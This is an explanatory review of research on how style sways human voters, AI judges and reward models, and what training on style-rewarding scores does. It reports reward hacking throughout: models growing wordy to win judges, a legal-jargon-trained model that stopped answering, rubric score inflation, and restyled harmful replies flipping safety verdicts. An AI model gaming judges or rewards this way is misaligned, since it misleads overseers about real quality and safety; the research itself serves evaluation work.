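| Bold text | +11.0% | 52.6% |
| Length | +8.3% | 52.0% |
| Headers | +6.8% | 51.6% |
| Emojis | +3.3% | 50.8% |
| Lists | +1.7% (not significant) | 50.4% |

Vocabulary variety is the share of distinct words within a moving window of 50 words. It may reflect substance as much as style, because an answer with more technical terms or more specific information uses more distinct words.

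The measured effect of length is smaller here than on Arena, where a coefficient of 0.249 means 28% higher odds, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because Zilinskas and colleagues use the plain difference in length and Arena uses the relative one. Extra length appears to matter less once answers are long. One standard deviation more length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning among shorter answers and 6.3% higher odds among longer ones.

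In the French data, the raw comparison exaggerated the effect of bold text. Bold was associated with 29.1% higher odds of winning a vote before the researchers accounted for which model wrote each answer, and 11.0% higher odds afterwards. More than half of its apparent advantage came from differences between models that use a lot of bold and models that use less.

Even so, the full adjustment moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The site has its own style control. On 27 July 2026, switching it on moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

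Ratings follow a similar pattern to votes. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed PRISM, a dataset from late 2023 in which 1,396 people rated answers from 21 models on a scale from 1 to 100. They compared answers to the same prompt and adjusted for which model wrote each one. An increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with 5.6 more points, compared with 3.7 for the same increase in relevance to the prompt and 1.9 for lists and headings. The best and worst answers to a prompt typically differed by 52 points. Later in the conversations, when participants rated pairs of answers from the same model, the gain from length was only 1.8 points.

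Other preference data show an even weaker effect. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that longer answers were only slightly more likely to be chosen, and that sentiment and politeness each had little influence on their own.

### Does a cheerful tone win votes?

In April 2025, Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, extended Arena's style control to tone and emojis. They had a language model sort the answers into five tones, from very negative to very positive, and told it to ignore what the user had written. These are the win rates of three tones against the other two:

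| Tone of the answer | Against neutral | Against negative |
|---|---|---|
| Very positive | 64% | 78% |
| Positive | 59% | 71% |
| Very negative | 54% | 65% |

Neutral answers beat negative ones 64% of the time but lost to every other tone, even very negative. The researchers think very negative answers did well because some users had asked a chatbot to insult or make fun of them. In those cases, a harsh tone is part of what the user wanted, so it counts as substance.

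These win rates probably overstate the effect of tone, because they don't control for which model wrote an answer or how long it was. The regression controls for both, and its coefficients for tone are small (0.029 for very positive and −0.026 for neutral) compared with 0.238 for length. The coefficient for emojis is almost zero. Cheerful answers may have won largely because stronger or wordier models wrote them.

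### Votes on answers with planted errors

None of these analyses can show whether voters preferred a worse answer, because nobody knew which answers were correct. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, solved this by planting the flaws themselves. They took 40 questions that needed no special expertise and had GPT-4 write 12 versions of each answer. Some versions were correct, some contained factual errors, and others had the spelling or grammar mistakes of a language learner. Each kind came in two lengths, about 100 words and about 50. The researchers checked the answers by hand and edited any that didn't follow the instructions.

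The major errors were obvious. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga.

Two groups judged the answers in pairs: 377 crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay, and 20 people the researchers call experts, meaning they held at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country. The results are Elo ratings, a scale from chess on which a 100-point lead means an expected score of about 64%, with a tie counted as half a win.

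| Answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| One minor factual error, 100 words | 1074 | 1137 |
| Several minor factual errors, 100 words | 1032 | 1024 |
| Several major factual errors, 100 words | 1025 | 892 |
| Grammar mistakes, 100 words | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, 50 words | 970 | 1029 |

Among the crowd workers, several major errors lowered an answer's rating by 66 points, while halving its length lowered it by 121. These ratings imply that a long answer with several major errors would score 58% against a short, correct one. The workers also rated the long answer with major errors slightly above one with correct facts but poor grammar.

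The experts did penalize major errors, which lowered an answer's rating by 270 points. By their ratings, the long, false answer would score only 31% against the short, correct one. They were more forgiving of minor errors and rated an answer with one minor error well above a short, correct answer. Halving an answer's length lowered its expert rating by 133 points, about as much as it lowered the crowd workers' rating. The expert ratings are rough, though, because they come from only 200 comparisons.

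The preference for 100 words over 50 is partly about content, because a shorter answer usually contains less information. Stronger evidence that style moves votes is that the crowd workers cared little about major errors in answers of the same length.

Wu and Aji also asked for separate judgments of accuracy, helpfulness and language. This improved GPT-4's judgments of accuracy but did not significantly improve those of the crowd workers.

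### Confident answers hide their errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, varied how confident answers sounded by giving several models hidden instructions to write either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. The models summarized news articles, described products and wrote how-to guides. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each answer. The researchers carefully marked a subset of 300 answers per type of error themselves, because a change of tone might also change how many errors the models made.

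The crowd workers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger when the answers sounded more confident. It was about 5 percentage points for cautious answers, 16 for ordinary answers written without special instructions, and 22 for assertive ones. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers than in the ordinary ones, but the crowd workers found more.

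This is better evidence of a pure style effect than a correlation in votes, because it compares the errors people noticed with an estimate of the errors that were there. Its main weakness is that the researchers who made that estimate also designed the experiment, and they acknowledge that their markings may be biased.

Factual errors also had a modest effect on overall ratings. In a separate experiment, Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten kinds of error and another group score the same answers from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most, much more than factual errors or misrepresentations of the source text did.

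### Why voters reward style

Length, headings and a confident tone are visible at once, while checking a fact can take several minutes of searching. People who judge many answers look for shortcuts, as Hosking and colleagues point out, and surface features are the easiest ones. Their annotators agreed closely on whether an answer was a refusal, which is obvious at a glance, and much less on whether it contained a factual error. The problem may be worse on a site like Arena, where people often ask questions because they don't know the answer.

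The French votes fit this explanation. Bold text was associated with 15.8% higher odds of winning when people voted after a single message, but only 3.1% higher odds when they voted after a longer exchange. The advantage of a varied vocabulary, which a voter can notice only by reading, hardly changed. Zilinskas and colleagues caution that people choose whether to continue a conversation, so the difference may be due to differences in the users or their questions.

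First impressions can also affect judgments of accuracy. Hosking and colleagues showed annotators answers written for a different prompt, which made the answers irrelevant but their facts no less true. The annotators still marked them as less factual, apparently because they had already decided the answers were bad.

Voters care about accuracy. Participants in PRISM rated the importance of factual and informative answers at 89 out of 100 on average. But Chen, Zheng and Zhu found that these participants tended to see longer answers as more factual and informative, while the density of numbers and names made almost no difference. The link with length was weak, and partly reasonable, because a longer answer has room for more facts. Some of the preference for length is also a matter of taste, since participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave less weight to length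 in their later ratings.

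## How much does style move AI judges?

Style strongly affects some AI judges' verdicts but has almost no effect on those of others. The study that framed the question found that a judge penalized a rude or terse rewrite far more than a factual error, but the study's design exaggerates the difference. In newer measurements, correctness and safety affect verdicts most, and length still has some effect.

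### How an AI judge works

To use a language model as a judge, a developer gives it the criteria, a user's question, and one or two answers. The model usually writes a short assessment and ends with a verdict in a fixed format that a program can read.

Arena-Hard-Auto, a popular benchmark, uses 500 difficult questions that users had asked on Chatbot Arena. Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, describe how it produces a score:

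1. The model being tested answers each question, and so does a fixed baseline model, originally a version of GPT-4.
2. The judge writes its own answer, then compares the other two with it. The prompt tells it to look for mistakes and to consider whether each answer is helpful, relevant and concise.
3. The judge picks one of five verdicts, from "A is significantly better" through a tie to "B is significantly better".
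4. The judge repeats the comparison with the answers in the opposite order, because many judges favor an answer for its position.
5. A Bradley-Terry model turns the resulting 1,000 verdicts into a win rate against the baseline.

In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten reasoning models classify 600 answers as accurate or inaccurate. A more detailed prompt lowered the judges' leniency by 28.9 percentage points, and switching models changed it by as much as 56.1 points. The share of correct classifications rarely changed much, so two judges can be right about equally often and still pass very different numbers of answers.

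### Feuer and colleagues' experiments

Feuer and colleagues rewrote the Arena-Hard prompt around five criteria: correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style. They told the judge not to favor longer answers or mix the criteria. The judge gave a verdict on each criterion and then an overall one. Most of the models compared were fine-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters.

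The researchers ran this setup with four judges: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. These are the average correlations between each criterion and the overall verdict:

| Criterion | Correlation with the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| Style | 0.999 |
| Completeness | 0.963 |
| Correctness | 0.881 |
| Safety | 0.727 |
| Conciseness | 0.114 |

In a second experiment, the researchers altered every answer from the best-performing fine-tuned model and had GPT-4o mini judge the answers again. They also used GPT-4o mini to make the style changes, but inserted the factual errors themselves.

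| Change to every answer | Share of the score lost |
|---|---|
| Bland, repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Text compressed as far as possible | 63% |
| Sarcastic, jeering tone | 96% |

Feuer and colleagues concluded that AI judges weight style more heavily than factuality and safety. They used this to explain why one of the 8-billion-parameter models ranked above GPT-4. Its answers were wordy, didactic and blandly polite, a pattern they call stylistic reward hacking.

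Some decorations helped, but when the researchers added references to reputable sources, the score fell by almost half, and the judge often called the citations unnecessary.

### Does the correlation show a preference for style?

The 0.999 figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same judge scored style and gave the overall verdict in one reply. An answer that made a good general impression could have done well on both. This is the halo effect, which psychologists have documented in human raters since 1920. To avoid it, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses a separate request for each criterion in its main tests.

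Feuer and colleagues' own data are consistent with this. They ran a factor analysis on 12,000 judgments by GPT-4o, looking for a few hidden variables that could explain the correlations between scores. Correctness, completeness and style all depended about equally on one factor, which the researchers named "quality". The published loadings imply a correlation of about 0.81 between style and correctness. Either the well-written answers really were more often correct, or one impression shaped both scores.

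In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) measured the halo effect. Twelve AI judges graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on five competencies. Sunkavalli removed the parts of the scores that a statistical model could attribute to the essay, the judge and the competency, then checked how strongly the remainders correlated between competencies. With six of the cheaper judges, asking for each competency separately instead of all in one reply cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16. Scoring everything together evidently makes different qualities look more alike than they are.

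People show the halo effect too. When AI judges and two trained human raters scored the same traits of the same essays, no AI judge showed a stronger halo effect than the human who showed more of it. Sunkavalli considers the comparison unsettled because an earlier version suggested the opposite.

Reading the 0.999 correlation as a preference for surface style has two further problems. The correlations appear to compare the total scores of whole models, since a rank correlation of exactly 1 for all four judges would be very unlikely across thousands of individual verdicts. Most aspects of quality rise together among models that differ widely in strength. The style criterion also rewarded varied vocabulary, creativity and a friendly tone, and penalized long lists and generic introductions, so a high correlation with it can't show that judges reward length or formatting.

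A halo effect would have raised the winning models' conciseness scores along with their other scores, but the correlation was only 0.114. The judges seem to have detected that the winners were wordy and preferred them anyway. Some of those long answers may have deserved to win, since they were also rated as more complete.

A follow-up paper, *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025), introduced schematic adherence, the share of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts that its scores on the stated criteria explain. For one judge, DeepSeek-R1-32B, those scores left more than 90% of the variation unexplained. Most of the criteria also had correlations above 0.93 with one another. When criteria overlap that much, the one that correlates most strongly with the verdict isn't necessarily the one that decides it.

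### A wrong fact and a new tone are different sizes of change

The losses in the second experiment aren't directly comparable. One of the published examples is a page-long answer about building a chatbot that searches spreadsheets and PDF files. The wrong version changes only one bullet point, to recommend formatting the data inconsistently, while the sarcastic version mocks the user in almost every line. A judge could reasonably penalize the sarcastic version more, because an answer written to annoy the reader is less helpful.

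The compressed version also lost some substance. The researchers told GPT-4o mini to preserve factual claims but to cut helpful tips and code comments, so part of the 63% loss may be a fair penalty for missing material.

Still, the amount of rewriting doesn't fully explain the losses, because the bland version also changed wording throughout the answer and lost only 8%. And a 13% loss is small if the error would mislead someone who followed the advice. The experiment can't establish how judges weigh style against truth in general. That would require varying the number and severity of errors while holding length and tone constant, as Wu and Aji did in part with their planted errors.

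### Do judge-based rankings match tests with known answers?

Feuer and colleagues also compared how four benchmarks ranked eight leading models. HELM and LiveBench grade answers against known solutions. Arena-Hard uses an AI judge, and Chatbot Arena uses human votes.

| Pair of benchmarks | Correlation |
|---|---|
| HELM and LiveBench | 0.94 |
| Arena-Hard and Chatbot Arena | 0.81 |
| HELM and Chatbot Arena | 0.68 |
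| LiveBench and Chatbot Arena | 0.65 |
| LiveBench and Arena-Hard | 0.51 |
| HELM and Arena-Hard | 0.40 |

The AI judge agreed with human voters much better than with the tests that have known answers. But with only eight models, the 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.40 runs from about −0.42 to 0.86 by the usual formula, so the true correlation could be strong or absent. The two kinds of benchmark also measure different things, because a useful reply to an open-ended request takes more than factual knowledge.

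For a broader check, the researchers built SOS-Bench ("Substance Outweighs Style Benchmark"). It combines 19 existing benchmarks with more than 150,000 test items, all with known answers, and scores world knowledge, instruction following and safety separately. They tested three fine-tuned Llama 3 8B models on it before and after preference optimization, which is further training on pairs of answers where one is marked as better. The table gives the change in points.

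| Data used in the first stage | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

In all three cases, the AI judge's score clearly improved while world knowledge got slightly worse. A developer who looked only at Arena-Hard would have missed that loss. The sizes of the changes aren't directly comparable, since Arena-Hard measures win rate and the other columns measure accuracy.

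Feuer and colleagues overstate their findings when they write in their abstract that judges' preferences "do not correlate" with concrete measures of safety, knowledge and instruction following. The model with the largest gain on Arena-Hard also had the largest gains in safety and instruction following, although the instruction-following changes were within the margin of error.

### What newer judges give weight to

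The judges in those experiments date from 2023 and 2024. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied 21 newer judges, including Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 and several Qwen 3.5 models. They compared 50,013 pairs of answers, first overall and then on 87 attributes such as clarity, factual accuracy and verbosity. Each judge assessed each attribute in a separate request, then again with the two answers in reverse order, which took 182.7 million requests in all.

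The researchers then fitted a logistic regression for each judge to predict its overall choice from its attribute judgments. Each attribute gets a weight, scaled so that the average size is 1. The table below gives, for each of nine attributes, the average weight and how often a judge consistently rated the two answers differently on that attribute. The last column is the product of the two, a rough guide to how much an attribute influences verdicts across the whole dataset.

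| Attribute | Size of weight | Difference seen | Weight × frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness | 5.37 | 13% | 0.68 |
| Final-answer correctness | 3.94 | 35% | 1.38 |
| Instruction adherence | 2.28 | 50% | 1.13 |
| Conciseness | 1.29 | 60% | 0.77 |
| Factual accuracy | 1.15 | 40% | 0.46 |
| Verbosity | 0.80 | 65% | 0.52 |
| Assertiveness | 0.64 | 49% | 0.31 |
| Formatting | 0.41 | 38% | 0.16 |
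| Depth | 0.27 | 59% | 0.16 |

In these results, a difference in harmfulness or in whether the conclusion is correct affects AI judges several times as much as a difference in verbosity or formatting. But answers differ in length far more often than in harmfulness, so verbosity has nearly as much influence overall as harmfulness.

Judges may still value depth despite its low weight. Long answers also tend to have more depth, detail, breadth and specificity, so any effect of length is split among these attributes, as it was between length and lists in LMSYS's regression. The weights in the table are averages of absolute values, so they don't show direction. A judge that rewards verbosity and a judge that punishes it both raise the figure.

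Halo effects are less of a concern here than in the 2024 study because the judges rated each attribute separately. Cao and colleagues also replaced each judge's own opinion on each attribute with the majority opinion of 19 judges and refitted the weights. Correctness still had a large weight, and the regression predicted verdicts almost as well (82.0%, down from 82.2%). The weight on harmfulness fell by more than half, so a judge's low overall assessment of an answer may have influenced whether it rated the answer as harmful.

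Even when two judges chose different answers, they agreed on which answer had more of an attribute in 85.9% of the comparisons where both had a consistent view. Much of the disagreement came from how they weighed the attributes. Mistral Small 24B gave formatting the largest positive weight of all 87 attributes when the researchers used the majority opinions. Gemma 3 27B gave more weight to empathy than to correctness.

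Those priorities also make the judges less accurate. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's attribute judgments but learned new weights from the reference labels in each dataset, average agreement with those labels rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. But how often the labels favor the more verbose answer varies by dataset. Picking the more verbose answer matches 79% of the labels in Nectar, a dataset labeled by AI, but only 27% in PPE Best-of-K, whose labels come from benchmarks.

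### How often restyling changes a safety verdict

Safety judges decide whether a model's reply to a dangerous request is harmful, and many published safety scores are based on their verdicts. In September 2026, Zhou, Ye and colleagues tested whether these verdicts hold up when the surrounding text changes how a reply sounds but the reply itself stays intact. Their paper takes its main title, *Style Over Substance*, from Wu and Aji. They tested eight judges on 600 replies, half of them harmful and half refusals.

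Altering a reply's style rarely changed most judges' verdicts. For Claude Haiku 4.5, no alteration of a harmful reply changed more than 0.4% of correct verdicts. GPT-4o mini and Llama Guard 4 were the exceptions. One alteration turned 19.9% of GPT-4o mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe". Chance doesn't explain this result, because GPT-4o mini changed its verdict on only 0.5% of replies when it judged the same text repeatedly. For Llama Guard 4, a model built for content moderation, two alterations turned 12.3% and 8.3% of correct "unsafe" verdicts into "safe".

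The rates of 8 to 20% overstate the effect of style alone, because those changes also added a claim that could be relevant to the verdict. Changing only the tone flipped 2.1% of GPT-4o mini's correct verdicts and 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's. These effects are small, and the evidence that any single tone change has an effect is only suggestive.

Grading instructions to ignore tone and framing and look only for usable harmful content cut GPT-4o mini's worst rate from 19.9% to 1.7%. The first prompt had also included a general instruction to judge content over tone, but that was not enough.

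Zhou and colleagues propose that anyone who publishes a safety score should also report how sensitive it is to style, much as one would report the error of a measuring instrument. The evaluator would restyle the replies without changing their content, run the judge again and publish the share of verdicts that changed. This would be cheap, since their whole experiment cost under $10 in model fees. They tested only small and mid-sized general-purpose judges, so their figures may not apply to the strongest models.

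### Has the bias shrunk?

The bias has probably shrunk in many newer judges, but the evidence is indirect because none of these studies ran the same style test on judges from both 2023 and 2026. Stronger judges tend to show less length bias, but they still show some.

JudgeProfile offers the best comparison of older and newer judges, listing the three largest positive weights for each of 19 models. Empathy or formatting is in the top three for four of the seven models released in 2025, but for only one of the twelve released in 2026, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The other eleven give their largest weights to qualities such as correctness, following instructions, sound strategy and well-calibrated confidence. However, half of the newer models come from the Qwen family, so the difference may partly reflect one developer's training methods. The panel also has no proprietary GPT, Claude or Gemini models.

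Other measurements show that the bias remains uneven. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports style bias ranging from 0.10 to 0.76 before correction, and finds that length bias differs between model families. A correction tuned on one company's judge may therefore fail on another's. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) found that sensitivity to formatting was generally fairly large and varied a lot, but its four judges were older models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini.

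A newer version of a judge isn't always better. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models. The halo measure fell from 0.38 to 0.16 between Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 Maverick, but rose from 0.25 to 0.49 between Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova 2 Lite. It barely changed in the Claude models. Severity shifted in every pair. On a 1,000-point scale, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, and it agreed less with the human scores. A developer who upgrades a judge mid-project could mistake such a shift for a change in the models being graded.

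## What happens when a model is trained on a score that rewards style?

Training on a score that rewards style tends to make answers longer and more elaborate, and the score rises more than quality does. The effect on quality depends on how much the score also reflects substance. With an ordinary reward model, quality tends to improve at first and then level off or fall. In one experiment where the score measured only style, the model almost stopped answering the questions.

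### The over-optimization curve

To avoid the cost of human votes, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, had a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels and optimized a language model against them. They used the gold score as an audit measure.

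The score they optimized kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Two formulas fit the gold score well:

best-of-n: d × (α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: d × (α − β·log d)

Here d is the square root of the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the original model, α reflects how fast the gold score improves at first, and β reflects how fast that gain shrinks. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula using results for up to 1,000 candidates per prompt, then tested it on up to 60,000.

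Independent, normally distributed error in the smaller models would, alone, slow the gold score's rise but never reverse it. Something like the extremal variant of Goodhart's law must therefore also be involved.

Larger reward models and more data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. Penalizing distance from the original model worked much like stopping training early, and it didn't improve the gold score at a given distance. The gold model only predicts human votes, so the curve can't show style biases that the model shares with the voters.

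Later work refined the role of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K)),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted divergence. Optimizing further stops helping once K exceeds roughly log M, and extra data raises that ceiling very slowly. Doubling the ceiling requires four times the logarithm, which means going from 100 relevant comparisons to 100 million.

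The over-optimization curve also appears in methods that train directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' reinforcement-learning formula to win rates judged by GPT-4. Correcting for length didn't remove over-optimization and may have made it worse, so length can't be the whole cause.

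### How much of the gain was length?

Length accounted for much of the reward gain in some early training runs. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common form of reinforcement learning, to train 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers, Stack uses votes from technical question-and-answer sites, and RLCD contains AI-generated dialogues.

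To separate the effect of length from other improvements, the researchers sorted answers into 20-token bands and compared rewards within each band. They also trained models on a reward that depended only on how close an answer came to a target length. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models then compared each trained model with the model it started from.

| Preference data | Length before and after standard training, in tokens | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, standard training | Win rate, length-only reward |
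|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The 2% figure is rough, because few WebGPT answers from before and after training were of similar length. With a stronger penalty for moving away from the original model, the share rose to 15%. Stack's starting answers were already close to the length limit, so there was less to gain from making them longer.

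Word count alone can't explain the length-only result. On WebGPT, the model trained for length averaged 118 tokens and won 56% of comparisons, while the longest of eight answers from the original model averaged 141 tokens and won 48%. Training for length must have changed something else as well, and Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty on divergence discouraged repetitive padding, so the model wrote more descriptively. Without that penalty, the win rate fell to 53% on WebGPT and 51% on RLCD.

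According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), the most common form of reward hacking is amplifying superficial traits such as verbosity. But *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of training methods, reports that PPO didn't make answers less concise when the preference data also covered safety.

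### A model trained to sound like a lawyer

The reward models above contained at least some information about quality. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, removed it altogether. They trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters, on this reward:

reward = 1.0 × citations + 0.7 × legal jargon + 0.3 × length.

The researchers standardized the count for each feature by subtracting the original model's average and dividing by its standard deviation, then limited the result to between -3 and 3. An answer's correctness had no effect on its reward.

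The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The instructions told the model to reason about the scenario and end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". Training then repeated these steps:

1. The model wrote eight answers to each question, each limited to 256 tokens.
2. A program calculated the reward for every answer.
3. The algorithm compared each reward with the average for its group of eight.
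4. It made the above-average answers more likely and the below-average ones less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

After 476 training steps, which took about four hours on one graphics processor, the researchers tested the model on 320 questions it hadn't trained on.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Properly formatted answers | 90.0% | 10.9% |
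| Correct, out of questions answered | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |
| Citations per answer | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per answer | 0.09 | 1.08 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks and reached zero on nine. In one published example, the original model correctly replied "Answer: Yes" to a question about a consumer contract, while the trained model wrote 203 words explaining the clause without answering the question.

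### Why did the answers disappear?

A bare "Answer: Yes" scores about −1.1 under this reward, while the average answer in the second half of training scored about 1.0. If the researchers had added a bonus for correctness, it would have needed to exceed about 2 points to make a short, correct answer competitive.

That explains why answers got longer, but not why the long ones lacked a conclusion. Sahoo and Shenk prove that never giving a final answer is an optimal strategy if a response's citations, jargon and length don't depend on whether it includes the final line. Under that assumption, though, a long essay that ends with "Answer: Yes" earns the same reward as one without that line, so the proof doesn't show that the reward favors leaving out the conclusion.

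The reward for length keeps rising up to about 308 words, but the 256-token limit cuts essays off before that point. An essay that fills the limit leaves no room for the answer line, which comes last. A shorter essay would leave room for it but earn less reward for length.

The training logs fit this account. Average length rose from 136 tokens at step 5 to 250 in the second half of training, and ended at exactly 256. The researchers therefore can't tell whether the model learned to avoid committing itself or just ran out of space. They could test this by running the trained model with a higher limit, but haven't yet.

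The experiment also doesn't show that the model lost its ability to reason about law. It answered 35 questions and got 23 right (66%, with a 95% confidence interval from 49% to 79%). On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy among answered questions fell from 54% to 20%, but the 20% comes from only five answers.

The rise from 56% to 66% probably came from which questions the model still answered, so it isn't evidence of improvement either. Eighteen of the 35 answers came from two tasks, one on consumer contracts and one on whether a court ruling overturned an earlier one. On those tasks, accuracy among answered questions was 66% before training and 67% after.

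This is an extreme test with one model, one training run and one set of weights. It shows how much damage training can do when the score ignores substance completely, but not how much to expect under a real reward model.

### Two warning signals and their weaknesses

Sahoo and Shenk propose two main ways to detect the problem during training. Both compare the reward used for training with a "true reward", which is +1 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for no answer.

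The first is a rolling correlation between the two rewards over the most recent answers. A value near 1 would mean that answers with higher training rewards were also more often right. In this experiment it stayed near zero and ended at −0.02, which is good evidence that the reward was a poor guide to correctness. But the correlation was low throughout, so it did not clearly show when the model stopped answering. It also becomes uninformative once most answers are missing, because the true reward is then almost always zero.

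The second is the regret gap:

regret gap = (gain in training reward) − α × (gain in true reward).

The constant α converts true reward into units of training reward. The researchers estimate it from the first 10% of training, during which they assume the two rewards move together. A growing gap means the training reward has risen without a matching gain in correctness. Here the gap ended at about 1.1.

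The assumption about early training looks doubtful in this experiment. Between steps 15 and 45, within that first 10%, accuracy on the smaller test set fell from 50% to 33% while the training reward rose. If the two rewards moved in opposite directions then, α would be negative, and later losses of true reward would shrink the gap.

A bigger problem is that the true reward barely reflects the collapse. Before training, the model answered 160 of the 320 questions correctly and 128 incorrectly, for an average true reward of 0.10. Afterwards it answered 23 correctly and 12 incorrectly, for an average of 0.03. Accuracy fell by 43 percentage points, but the true reward fell by only 0.07 because staying silent scores the same as guessing. The regret gap therefore mostly measures the rise in the training reward. The share of questions answered would have been a simpler and far more informative measure.

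Both signals also require known correct answers, which developers often lack for open-ended questions.

### Training on a written rubric

Developers increasingly use rubrics to train models on open-ended questions. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt. An AI judge marks each criterion as met or not, and the answer's reward is the weighted share of criteria it meets. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions.

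Their design separates score inflation from narrowing unusually well. They tested for inflation by keeping the rubric fixed and comparing the training judge with three stronger judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6). They also asked those three judges to compare answers without the rubric, to test for narrowing.

The researchers used two training judges. GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both fields. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how many of the criteria newly marked as met by the training judge the whole panel rejected.

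| Training judge | Medical questions | Science questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, a growing share of the apparent progress was score inflation. The judge often gave full credit when an answer met only half of a two-part criterion, counted a point as made when it was only implied, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. Inflation also grew in medical training with larger models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, where the rejected share rose by about 25 percentage points.

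The figures for the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, may overstate its errors. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, it matched the experts about as well as the panel's members did, so some of its disagreements with the panel could be the panel's mistakes.

Scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, followed a similar pattern. Training with the weaker judge raised the score from 0.214 to a peak of 0.293 at step 200, but by step 450 it had slipped to 0.277, still above where it started. With the stronger judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at step 450.

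Mahmoud and colleagues also developed a warning signal that doesn't require correct answers. They have the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measure how much less probable those answers are when the rubric is hidden. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In all four main runs, the gap was smallest within 100 training steps of the panel score's peak. Under the weaker judge, the training score kept rising well past that point. But the signal tracks only progress on the rubric, so it can't detect the loss of a quality that the rubric omits.

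### A better judge can't repair an incomplete rubric

Even after medical training with the stronger judge, the panel's verdict depended on whether it used the rubric. With the rubric, it preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. Without it, the panel preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The panel also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
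|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The theory of omitted dimensions predicts this pattern. About 90% of the rubrics' weight went to criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a certain style. Less than 9% went to criteria for being correct or leaving out something undesirable. Over training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 28% to 43%, while the share they met of the other group fell slightly, from 52% to 50%. Average answer length nearly tripled, from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

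Answers can meet more criteria without improving in the quality those criteria are meant to measure, as the safety results show. The share of safety-disclaimer criteria that the answers met rose from 26% to 60%, the largest gain of any type, but the panel's safety rating didn't improve.

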